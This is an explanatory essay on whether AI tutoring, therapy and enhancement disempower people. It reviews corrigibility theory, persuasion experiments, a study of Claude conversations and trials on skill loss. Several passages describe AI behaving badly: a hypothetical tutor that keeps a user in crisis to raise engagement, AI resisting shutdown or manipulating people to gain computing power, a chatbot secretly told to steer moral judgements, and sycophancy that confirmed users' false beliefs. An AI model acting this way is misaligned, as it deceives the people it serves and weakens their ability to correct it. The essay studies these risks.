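# When AI changes people through education, therapy or enhancement: does it disempower them?

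## What would it mean for an AI to disempower someone by changing them?

In writing about artificial intelligence, disempowerment means losing the ability to understand one's situation, judge it by one's own values and act on that judgement. Some writers use the word more narrowly, to mean losing options or control over events, and researchers who study chat logs use a version limited to a single situation, which they can score. The usual worry is that AI systems will make decisions in place of people, but an AI can also change the people themselves. Teaching, therapy, habit coaching and mental enhancement all work by changing what someone believes, wants or can do, and people ask for them for that reason. So anyone who wants AI never to disempower people has to explain how good teaching differs from successful manipulation.

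Ana, a trainee at a law firm, has wanted to become a partner since she was at school. She asks an AI to teach her philosophy for an hour most evenings. A year later, she has resigned and teaches in a primary school for much less money, and she is glad she switched. Did the AI disempower her?

Most people will want to know more before they answer. The AI may have set out the best arguments it could find on several sides, answered Ana's questions and left the conclusions to her. Or its training may have rewarded it for keeping users talking, and it may have learned that people in a crisis about their lives come back every night, then chosen readings that kept her in one. Ana writes the same resignation letter and is equally glad in both cases, so we can't tell the two cases apart by how she feels afterwards.

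The help could take other forms. In therapy, Ana might ask for relief from panic before deadlines and find, once the panic is gone, that she has little reason to stay at the firm. A habit coach might start with her phone use and end up changing her evenings and then her friendships. Or a surgeon might give her an implant that lets her remember everything she reads, and legal work that used to challenge her could become dull without anyone giving her an argument for seeing it differently.

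### What changed in Ana

Ana's beliefs, preferences, values or capacities could have changed, and everyday speech doesn't clearly distinguish them. A belief is something she takes to be true, such as that the partners at her firm are happy. A preference, which may be passing or lasting, ranks one option over another, such as partnership over teaching. A value is a lasting principle she uses to judge many situations, such as that achievement is the measure of a life, and it is more fundamental than any single preference. A capacity is something she is able to do, such as reason, remember or control her impulses.

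A change in one of these usually changes the others. If Ana learns that the partners are mostly miserable, her preference for joining them may reverse while her values stay the same. If the lessons make her better at spotting weak arguments (a capacity), she may examine her own reasons for wanting the partnership and give up some of those beliefs. Preferences can also become values. If she chooses the reading over the networking dinner often enough, honesty in argument can become a standard she applies to colleagues, and eventually to her clients. A new value then affects the rest, because it influences what she notices, what she looks up and which skills she neglects.

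This makes it hard to protect values by policing only the attempts to change them. An AI that tells Ana only true facts about law firms can still change her a lot by choosing which ones. It is also hard, even for Ana, to know which layer changed. She could say, consistent with everything that happened that year, either that she has new values or that she always cared about being useful to people and had been wrong about how a lawyer can be useful.

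### Why researchers want AI to defer to people

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and many of them expect the early attempts to go wrong. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives three reasons why people may need to change an AI's goal after building it. They may have specified the goal badly, as when optimising for user approval made models flatter their users. The AI may have learned a different goal from the one they specified. Or the people may now want something else, possibly because of information the AI gave them. But almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist the change, because the goal is less likely to be achieved if the AI stops pursuing it.

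The proposed remedy is corrigibility, an AI's disposition to let its principal understand, correct, redirect and shut it down. The principal is the human whose instructions and corrections the AI should accept. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents corrigibility as an alternative to encoding all of human morality, since the AI can be wrong about ethics as long as people can still stop or modify it. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, the researcher Max Harms goes further and proposes training AI with deference to human control as its only objective and no moral values.

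A plan like this relies on human judgement for safety. An AI that leaves its principal confused or helpless has removed that safeguard, even if it obeys every order. Ana's year of lessons suggests that an AI could also remove it less noticeably, by changing her into someone who gives different orders while it continues to obey her.

Soares and colleagues saw the danger of an AI disempowering people by changing them when they set out the idea of corrigibility in 2015. They asked that an AI tolerate or help with attempts to alter it or turn it off, that it not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers, that it repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and that it preserve people's ability to correct it even as it builds new systems. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. Researchers dispute the exact definition,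 and the ban on manipulation has proved hard to express mathematically.

The attempt by Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, is worth following closely, because it shows where the difficulty sits. Their running example is a chatbot whose training rewards it for the time a person spends with it. For the user to be in control, the chatbot must follow the user's instructions and must also not inappropriately influence the decision to disengage. They turn this into three conditions. The AI is *obedient* if it is certain to shut down when the person asks. The person is *vigilant* if they ask whenever stopping would be better than going on, given what they know:

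$$E[U \mid \text{what the person knows}] < E[U_{\text{stop}} \mid \text{what the person knows}] \Rightarrow \text{the person asks for shutdown}$$

Here *U* is the person's utility, a number for how good the outcome is for them. The AI must behave so that the person stays vigilant. It is *cautious* if the expected result of shutting it down is never worse than neutral, which stops it from making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI meeting all three conditions leaves the person no worse off than neutral in expectation.

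The result rules out threats, lies and withheld information as ways to avoid shutdown. But Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the AI could still influence the person's mood, their preferences, or their instructions about anything other than shutdown, provided it also does enough good. In their example, an AI cures cancer and manipulates someone into giving it more computing power.

Ana's case exposes another gap, because her lessons may have changed *U*, the utility in the formula. By her current values, continuing the lessons was at every point better than stopping, so she was vigilant in never asking to stop, and the AI passes. But if we use the values she started with, she should have asked to stop some time in the spring, and the AI fails. The definition takes *U* as given, so it provides no way to choose between these verdicts.

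Removing the AI's motive to manipulate people helps with only part of this problem. Hudson constructs goals under which the AI earns what it would have earned by refusing all corrections, plus a small bonus for accepting them. Such an AI gains nothing by preventing a correction, so it has no reason to change Ana in order to escape one. But if its job is to teach her philosophy, it will change her anyway, without any aim of avoiding correction. Under Hudson's construction, a correction also counts whenever it arrives through the designated channel, regardless of where the request came from, so Ana's corrections would still count after the AI had thoroughly altered her.

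Ana is a customer, and may not be the only party the AI serves. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, notes that an AI agent usually answers to several parties, including its developer, the organisation that deploys it and the end user, whose interests may conflict. The survey distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a merely submissive one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. A tutor could be perfectly corrigible towards a company that profits from Ana's late-night crises. For most purposes it is simplest to assume that Ana is the only principal, since the puzzle remains even then.

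### Having options, getting what one wants, governing oneself

When people disagree about whether Ana lost power, it is often because they mean different things by "power". It can mean having many options, or getting what one wants. In a third sense, a person has power when she governs herself, which philosophers call autonomy, and her motives are in the relevant sense her own.

Judged by her options, Ana has both lost and gained. She has closed off the partnership and cut her income, but she can now consider kinds of work she would never have thought of. Researchers have put versions of this idea into formulas, but any such formula still depends on a decision about whether an option counts as lost when the person no longer wants it.

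Whether she is getting what she wants depends on whether we use her wants from this year or last year. She is doing well by this year's wants because she has the job she would now choose, but she has lost what she cared about most a year ago.

Self-government is a separate matter, because we can't infer much about it from her salary or her contentment. If the AI taught her fairly, she may govern herself better than before, especially if her ambition to be a partner came from her parents and she had never examined it. But she may govern herself less if the AI kept her in turmoil to keep her online, even if her job suits her perfectly.

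An AI can disempower someone in one of these senses and not in another. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that first manipulates its user and then does the opposite of whatever the user instructs. But it has worked out the user's underlying values, and it shuts down whenever that would serve them. The user gets the right result every time, though their instructions never have the effect they intended. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* contains a more general proof that net benefit to humans and corrigibility are logically independent, so an AI can have either without the other. Whether things go well for Ana therefore doesn't show whether she is still in charge.

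Whether the memory implant disempowers Ana also depends on which meaning we use. She can do more than before but enjoys her work less, and the implant may not have changed her motives at all. She is empowered if power means having options, but worse off if it means satisfaction, at least until she finds harder work.

### Forbidding influence and excusing it

A rule that an AI should leave people as it found them would forbid too much, though a developer alarmed by the attention-seeking tutor might adopt it. Taken strictly, the rule would forbid telling Ana when the next train leaves, because that changes a belief. If it protected only values, it would still forbid a serious philosophy course and a good deal of therapy, because these can change what people value.

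Worse, the rule would require the kind of influence it was meant to prevent. Suppose the AI can predict that a certain book will unsettle Ana's ambition. To keep her as she is, it must steer her towards something duller or answer her best questions blandly. She then remains a trainee lawyer because the AI has managed her reading without telling her, which is manipulation on the rough definition above. Nor is this neutral compared with how she would have developed had the AI done nothing, since a friend might have lent her the same book.

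The opposite mistake is to allow any influence that the person later approves. This has an obvious appeal: it leaves the verdict to Ana, and it doesn't stop anyone from teaching her. But Ana approves in both versions of the story. An AI that can change what she values can change the standards she uses to look back on the change, and the more thoroughly it does so the more reliable her approval becomes. A rule of this kind gives the most complete manipulation the best chance of passing. (The same goes for an AI that stopped her from changing. Ana the contented trainee, who never read the book, would approve of that too.)

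Nora Ammann explains why both mistakes have to be avoided at once. *Premise one* (Ammann 2023), the first in a series of essays on what she calls the value change problem, claims that human values are malleable. A workshop abstract, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, sets out the argument. Values can change, some changes are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values develop. Those who build AI must therefore make sure that it will "neither cause value change illegitimately, nor forestall legitimate cases of value change", in individuals or in society as a whole. Legitimacy here depends on how a change comes about, not on whether the new values are better than the old. People can therefore compare the two versions of Ana's year without first agreeing on whether teaching is a finer life than law. In her essays,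 Ammann judges whether a change is legitimate by how far the person determined it for herself.

I doubt the problem goes away if Ana's deepest values never changed and a year of philosophy only taught her what they required of her. The attention-seeking tutor could still have misled her about what those values required, and somebody would still have to say which ways of changing her beliefs about that were fair.

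The duty not to forestall legitimate change is the more unusual half of the claim. An AI that never happens to mention philosophy to Ana has hardly wronged her. The case against it is much stronger if she asks for the lessons and it waters them down without telling her, or if it filters everything she sees to fit the ambitious trainee she was when she signed up. A lot of ordinary software falls between these cases by recommending more of what people already like, and the abstract's wording doesn't settle how much of that counts as forestalling.

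The third step is of another kind, since whether AI systems really do change what people value is a question of fact.

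## Do conversations with AI change what people believe and value?

There is now little doubt that conversations with AI can change beliefs. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to explain why, then had OpenAI's GPT-4 respond to the specific evidence each person gave. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average and was still down two months later. Other researchers have since used AI to shift political opinions. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes one experiment in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had personal information about the people it was addressing. In another, a biased writing assistant shifted people's attitudes on social issues even though the researchers had warned them about the bias.

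A person can lose a belief like this and keep all her values. Values are harder to study because they show up across many situations and psychologists expect them to change over years. Two experiments from 2026 studied whether talking to a chatbot changes them. In one, the researchers told the chatbot which way to push people, and in the other they told it not to push at all.

### A chatbot with orders to persuade

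Teng and colleagues recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong. Each read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. They rated each behaviour from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and rated it again. They discussed the behaviour in four of the conversations and something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs, in the other four. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight behaviours again.

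The chatbot ran on Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. It tried to lower first ratings above 5, the middle of the scale, and raise those below it. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. Its instructions described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and forbade it to reveal which way it was pushing. To make people stricter, it asked about foreseeable harm, the duties of a role and anyone they had overlooked. To make them more lenient, it asked about motives, pressure and whether the damage could be undone. These are fair questions that a good ethics teacher would also ask, but she wouldn't ask only the ones that favoured a direction she had secretly picked in advance.

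Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot pushed. Of the 47 people who returned, it had pushed 26 to rate at least one behaviour higher, and their average rating for those behaviours rose from 3.19 to 4.44 straight after the conversation and was 4.67 two weeks later. It had pushed all 47 to rate at least one behaviour lower, and their average rating for those behaviours fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then 6.81. Average ratings for the behaviours they hadn't discussed barely changed. The ratings two weeks later did not differ significantly from those given right after the conversation, whether the chatbot had pushed up or down, although the abstract describes the effect as strengthening over that time.

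Each person served as their own comparison, which makes a small sample more informative but can make chance look like persuasion. Extreme ratings are partly chance, so people asked again on another day tend to answer closer to the middle, which is also the direction the chatbot was pushing. The average for the undiscussed behaviours can't reveal this drift, because falling high ratings and rising low ratings cancel out. When Teng and colleagues separated the two, they found no drift within the five minutes, so the immediate effect looks real. By the follow-up, though, high ratings for undiscussed behaviours had fallen significantly without any persuasion, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that some of the two-week effect in the lenient direction would have happened anyway. This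 is less of a concern in the stricter direction, where the jump was more than twice as large, but that result is based on 26 people.

People in the control rounds talked about pets, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being steered from the effect of thinking about a case for five minutes with a chatbot that asks questions. A second chatbot that discussed the same behaviour without steering would have helped. People asked to rate a case again right after discussing it may also guess that the experimenter expects a different number.

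Teng and colleagues also report that participants were unaware of the influence. They inferred this because participants rated the persuading chatbot and the small-talk chatbot about equally likeable and convincing. But we can notice that a friend is trying to persuade us and like her no less, and it isn't clear what it means to rate small talk about cats as convincing. Asking participants directly whether the chatbot had been steering them would have provided better evidence.

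The title refers to moral values, but the ratings cover only eight particular cases. The participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, which gives a rough check on how far the change spread. Punishment ratings shifted modestly after the conversation, and the overall shift had disappeared two weeks later. If the students had become more forgiving of nepotism in general, they would probably have wanted lighter penalties for it too. Teng and colleagues reply that they aimed the chatbot only at judgements of immorality, and that psychologists treat punishment as a separate response. They may be right, but then the students changed their verdicts on only a few cases, which is a smaller change than what happened to Ana.

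### A chatbot with orders to recommend nothing

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured something closer to lasting values. They asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas from Reddit in a single session of about half an hour. Each dilemma set a person's own interests against their ties to others. A man must choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where his partner is happy, a teenager's stepfather wants him to study law, and a carer has signed a lease two hours from the family that depends on him.

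After writing each piece of advice, the participants filled in part of a standard values questionnaire, which describes people with various priorities and asks "how much like me" each one is, on a scale from 1 to 6. It groups values into four families: openness to change (OC), self-enhancement (SE, which covers achievement and power), conservation (CO, which covers security and tradition) and self-transcendence (ST, concern for others and for the world). Someone who gives everything a 5 has the same priorities as someone who gives everything a 3, so the researchers first subtracted each person's average rating. They then calculated a score for personal focus:

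$$\text{personal focus} = \frac{4\,\text{OC} + 3\,\text{SE}}{7} - \frac{5\,\text{CO} + 5\,\text{ST}}{10}$$

The weights depend on how many questions each family had. A score of zero means a person values their own interests and their relations with others equally, and a positive score means they put their own interests first.

The first and third dilemmas involved no AI. For the second, three groups of 50 had up to ten minutes to discuss the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The model was instructed to act as a thinking partner and not to recommend anything, and the instructions named no values. The fourth group read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

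All four groups began on the social side of zero. After the conversations, the three chat groups had moved towards personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the group that only read (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). Rahman and colleagues note that psychologists get effects of about this size when they deliberately try to change people's reported values. Nearly all of the shift came from higher scores for self-enhancement. People said they cared more about achievement and status, but not much less about others.

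By the third dilemma, the differences from the reading group were close to zero. Only about two-thirds of the gap closed because the chat groups moved back. The rest closed because the reading group also kept drifting slowly towards personal focus. One difference that outlasted the conversation was that people in the chat groups had become more alike in how strongly they ranked some values above others, though not in which values they ranked highest.

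It is unclear why three models from competing companies would all nudge people the same way. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models reflect the individualism of the Western, educated populations whose values they tend to express, and they cite many audits that found this individualism in what models write. However, they didn't trace it through the conversations, and how much of the model's wording a person reused in their advice did not predict how far that person's values moved. The conversation stage also took longer than the reading stage, about 13 minutes compared with 9, so some of the shift could come from extra time spent thinking about a hard choice. We also don't know whether talking to a sensible friend for ten minutes would have had the same effect, because neither experiment tested this.

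### What the two experiments show together

The second experiment is evidence that a tutor could change Ana's values even if it never told her what to do. People's priorities shifted even though the model withheld its opinion. A model that does this still chooses what to bring up. People's ratings of how much they liked or trusted the model did not reliably predict whose priorities shifted.

The experiments also don't establish that directed influence lasts longer than undirected influence, even though the directed effect survived two weeks and the undirected one was gone within half an hour. Teng and colleagues returned to the same eight cases, so participants could remember the arguments they had heard or the last number they had given. Rahman and colleagues gave people a new dilemma and asked about their values in general, where any influence is much less likely to show up. The participants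 also lived in different countries and talked to different models in different languages. Finding out whether a hidden aim makes influence last would require testing both kinds of chatbot on the same cases and asking the same questions afterwards.

Psychologists distinguish a person's lasting priorities among values, which change slowly, from the values active while she makes a particular judgement. Rahman and colleagues argue that they temporarily shifted the active values and left the lasting priorities alone. If so, the participants were probably back to normal an hour later. But the advice they wrote in the meantime may still have been affected, because the values active at the time are the best predictor of what people choose. Similarly, if Ana resigns from her job minutes after talking to her tutor, it won't help her much that her priorities are back to normal by morning.

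A temporary shift might also become lasting if it were repeated most evenings for a year, but nobody has tested this with AI. Rahman and colleagues mention a single half-hour exercise, designed to make people care more about others, whose effects psychologists could still detect four weeks later. But a regular user might get used to a model's habits of emphasis and learn to discount them. The evidence so far covers periods of five minutes to two weeks, so it doesn't cover Ana's case.

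### Looking for disempowerment in ordinary use

Experiments show how a conversation with a chatbot can affect recruited participants. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead studied everyday use, analysing 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Claude over one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two researchers are academics.

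They needed a definition that they could apply to a single transcript, and they call it situational disempowerment. On this definition, a person is disempowered to the extent that

1. their beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
2. their value judgements are not authentic to their values, or
3. their actions are out of line with their values.

They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is scrubland. It might leave her with accurate beliefs about the forest but pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife, against her own values. Or she might know the facts and care about the forest, but submit a comment drafted by the AI that doesn't express her view.

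The definition leaves out several things that people often call disempowerment. Changed behaviour doesn't count in itself, since most technology is meant to change behaviour. Deferring to someone, as a patient does to a doctor, doesn't count either, unless it leads to false beliefs or to judgements and actions that aren't the person's own. Losing a skill counts only if the person needed it to see their situation accurately, judge it or act on their values, so a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars because he has GPS isn't disempowered. Someone can also keep all their abilities and still be disempowered in one situation, like the woman who sent the wrong comment although she could have written the right one.

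A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly scored the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from none to severe on each of the three dimensions. The stronger model rated a conversation severe for value judgements if the user systematically handed moral decisions to Claude, for instance by saying they trusted only its ethical guidance. It also checked conversations rated moderate or severe for signs that the distortion had actually happened. The figures below come from the paper and Anthropic's accompanying summary.

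| Type of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues point out that a service with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The rates also depend heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

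The severe figures should be read with some caution. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of human ratings, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Moderate potential for distorted action was about fifty times as common as severe potential, so if the model wrongly rated one in fifty moderate conversations as severe, those errors alone would account for the entire severe rate. The researchers also warn against treating their numbers as precise.

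The content of the conversations may matter more than the exact rates. Claude most often distorted beliefs by agreeing too readily, for instance by confirming a user's suspicion that relatives and government agencies were conspiring against them. It rarely made things up outright. For value judgements, Claude assessed other people's characters, calling a partner toxic or narcissistic, and users accepted what it said. For actions, it wrote complete messages to lovers and relatives, including emojis, and said how many hours to wait before sending them. Users asked for nearly all of this, and Anthropic stresses that they handed over their judgement voluntarily and Claude went along with it. This is a problem for the view that AI disempowers people only by manipulating them, because Claude did not need to bypass judgement that these users had stopped using.

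### Do people like being disempowered?

Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three types of disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the researchers can't tell whether Claude changed, people began to confide in it more, or different people started leaving ratings.

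The higher ratings matter because developers use human preferences to train AI. They commonly train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people would like best, and then reward the assistant for answers the preference model scores highly. If people like answers that disempower them, the assistant could learn to give more such answers.

To find out whether this happens, the researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then chose the best answer from larger and larger batches. Larger batches give the preference model more influence over the result, so if it favoured disempowering answers, their share should have risen with batch size. The share hardly changed. So although users apparently liked such answers, this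 preference model neither favoured nor penalised them.

The prompts were artificial, and another Claude model classified which answers were disempowering. The researchers noticed that it sometimes classified two answers with identical advice differently because one added a phrase like "but you know best". It is doubtful that such a phrase gives anyone more control over their own decision.

Ratings fell below average where there were signs that a user had actually made a value judgement or acted against their own values. Anthropic presents this as a reversal in which people enjoy such conversations at the time but think worse of them later. Some of the reversal follows from the method, though, because the signs the researchers looked for included statements of regret, such as "it wasn't me" from someone who had sent a message Claude wrote. People who had just said they regretted a conversation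 would be unlikely to rate it highly.

False beliefs are an exception. For these, the researchers looked for people who had acted on something untrue, for example by ending a relationship or preparing a public announcement, whether or not they regretted it. Most had no regrets, still believed the untrue thing, and rated the conversations above average.

Like Ana's gladness, regret is weak evidence because it depends on standards that the conversations may have changed. If months of conversation had persuaded a man that his cruel message was admirably frank, he would feel no shame, and the distortion would not show up in the data. In the main sample, Sharma and colleagues found no cases in which someone's value judgements had actually been distorted. They are careful not to call this reassuring, noting that people can lose themselves in a relationship and realise it only years later. We would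 expect the same result whether AI never distorts people's values or distorts them so thoroughly that they feel no regret.

The definition itself has the same limitation. It takes the person's values as given, as Carey and Everitt's formula does with utility, so it counts Ana as empowered whichever tutor she had, unless the tutor also left her with false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues hold that each person has to discover their own values and that an AI shouldn't substitute its own. A single transcript can't show whether Ana discovered her own values over a year or took on the tutor's.

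### Therapy

People who go into therapy are asking to be changed, and researchers have begun to test AI therapists in randomized trials. The best-known, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025), tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Symptoms improved more with Therabot than on a waiting list, according to *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025). This is a weak comparison, because almost any sympathetic attention might do better than a waiting list. Participants also said they could trust Therabot about as much as a human professional, according to *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (Dartmouth, 2025). If they do trust it that much, Therabot could influence their beliefs and values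 as well as their symptoms.

Later trials use stricter comparisons but address much the same questions. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or a group that only filled in assessments, and measured depression, anxiety and well-being. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI-DBT*, taught mindfulness to 45 students and compared a purpose-built system with a general chatbot and a static website. Students kept up with the purpose-built system best, in 71% of weeks compared with 42% for the chatbot, and their writing grew more positive in tone. The researchers say this doesn't establish a clinical benefit.

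None of these outcomes measures values. A trial like this could show that Ana's panic had gone without recording that she no longer wanted to be a lawyer. *Patient experience and psychologists' attitudes toward AI in psychological treatment*, a September 2026 paper, argues more broadly that symptom trials leave open how patients experience and evaluate these systems.

In 1955 the psychologist David Rosenthal gave twelve patients a questionnaire on moral values, covering sex, aggression and authority, before and after therapy with human therapists, and compared their answers with their therapists'. Patients who improved had moved towards their therapist's values, and those who didn't improve had tended to move away. The sample was very small, and the direction of cause is hard to establish, because clinicians may judge a patient healthier for coming to share a clinician's outlook. The shift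 towards therapists' values is still notable, because therapists are not supposed to teach their own morals and most would say they don't.

One trial of AI hints at something similar. Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression*, divided 60 Afghan women between ordinary GPT-4, a version instructed to listen supportively, and a waiting list. The more closely the language of patient and chatbot matched, the more the women's anxiety and depression fell. This doesn't show that the women adopted the chatbot's values, and the chatbot may have been matching its language to theirs. Researchers could easily test for a change in values with the questionnaire that Rahman and colleagues used, which takes a few minutes. They could give it to patients before and after treatment, and to the chatbot as well, then see whether the patients' answers had moved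 closer to the chatbot's. Other researchers have already had AI models fill it in and found that their answers differ from people's.

The results would need careful reading, because depression affects what people care about. A patient who begins to value ambition or friendship again may simply be getting well, and nobody would want a therapist to prevent that. Comparing her with patients who recovered with a different chatbot, or without one, would help separate the effects of recovery from her chatbot's influence.

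## Does help from AI leave people more able or less able?

Capacities are easier to test than values, because researchers can set people a task and count what they get right. But the count measures people's own capacity only if they can't use the AI during the task. If Ana finds the flaw in an argument while her AI tutor is open in another window, her answer shows what she and the tutor can do together, and the tutor may have done all the work. To find out whether the lessons changed her own capacity, researchers would have to test her on a new argument without the tutor.

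They would also need someone to compare her with. Ana might reason better after a year only because she had read a lot of philosophy, which she could have done with library books. So in a good trial, similar people practise without AI, and then everyone takes the same test unaided. The people who practised without AI are the baseline for how the others would have developed without it.

Outside schools, people rarely take such a test, which leaves a gap in the evidence. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), usage records cover huge numbers of people but show only what they produce with AI, while trials can measure what people have learned but only on a small scale. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) looked for evidence in competitive programming, where two people can submit equally good AI-assisted code although only one of them has learned anything.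 Yao followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a practice site that doesn't enforce limits on AI, and matched them with the entrants to two contests that ban AI and have in-person supervision. The pattern was consistent with the contests admitting people who used AI to support their practice and keeping out those who used it to replace practice. But people chose how to use AI, so weaker programmers may simply have relied on it more.

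### Students with an AI tutor

Randomized trials avoid that problem. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students practising mathematics. According to PsyPost, the trial ran in Turkey in autumn 2023, over four ninety-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms. Some students had a plain GPT-4 chatbot much like ChatGPT. Others had a guarded version instructed to give hints and hold back the answer, and the rest had no AI.

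During practice, grades were 48% higher with the plain chatbot and 127% higher with the guarded tutor than for students who practised alone. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised alone. Students who had used the guarded tutor did about as well as those who had practised alone, the broadcaster KQED reported. The guarded tutor's higher practice grades were therefore not evidence that it had made students more able.

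The students with the plain chatbot learned less mathematics than they otherwise would have, but they didn't forget what they already knew. Bastani and colleagues think they learned less because they used the chatbot as a crutch.

A trial at Harvard had a better result for AI. Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with an active-learning class, in which undergraduates work on physics problems together while the lecturer gives feedback. Students learned more in less time with the tutor and reported feeling more engaged and motivated, according to the summary in *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*. Miller told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that the course was already "very, very well taught", which made the comparison demanding. The researchers measured learning by comparing students' knowledge before and after the lesson, not by grading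 the exercises they did with the tutor.

KQED reported that Kestin gave the tutor the same feedback notes he planned to use in class and instructed it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. This makes it more like the guarded tutor in Turkey than the plain chatbot. The Harvard students were also learning the material for the first time, when a good explanation helps a lot, whereas the Turkish students were doing practice problems, where much of the benefit comes from working them out. This could explain why the Harvard tutor beat a good class and the guarded Turkish tutor only matched practising alone. The students also differed in age and subject, so it is hard to be sure.

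Averaging many studies doesn't settle whether AI help leaves people more able. *The effectiveness of GAI-assisted teaching methods in medical education*, a meta-analysis, pooled exam scores from 57 studies and found a large average benefit from teaching with generative AI. But the results varied widely, with a clear benefit in Asia and little in Europe or the Americas. And a higher exam score is evidence of greater ability only if the students sat the exam without AI.

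### Learning at work

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 professional software engineers, mostly junior, 35 minutes to write two features using Trio, a programming library that none of them knew. For a junior engineer, such a task is partly a way to learn the library. One group had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request, and the other worked without one. A few minutes later, both groups took a quiz without AI.

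The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. In its summary of the trial, Anthropic describes this as scoring 17% lower, but the gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of its members spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

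Shen and Tamkin then watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
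| Began with a question or two, but ended up having it write everything | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% |

The people in the first and fourth rows worked in almost the same way, but the two in the first row also asked follow-up questions about code they already had. The groups are tiny, however, and people chose their own approach, so someone curious enough to ask those questions might have scored 86% without any AI.

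### What happens after fifteen minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger trials on fractions and reading comprehension, with 1,222 people in all. In the first, American adults worked through 12 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so participants only had to type "answer?" to get the solution. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone faced three more problems. People who had had the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for those who had worked alone.

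The method probably caused some of this gap. Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying from the AI. In a second trial, they excluded people based on a test taken before the AI appeared, and they gave the control group a sidebar too, so that both groups later lost one. Of the 585 people who remained, those given the AI solved 71% of the final problems and the others solved 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

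Even this smaller gap may not be a loss of ability. Participants were paid the same whatever they answered, and skipped problems counted as unsolved, so up to half of the gap could come from people who could have found the answer but didn't bother. Liu and colleagues regard giving up as a harm in itself, because learning anything difficult takes persistence, and they suggest that AI gets people used to immediate answers. But the participants may just have been annoyed at losing a tool they had just been using, and a test given straight away can't show whether the effect would last until the next day.

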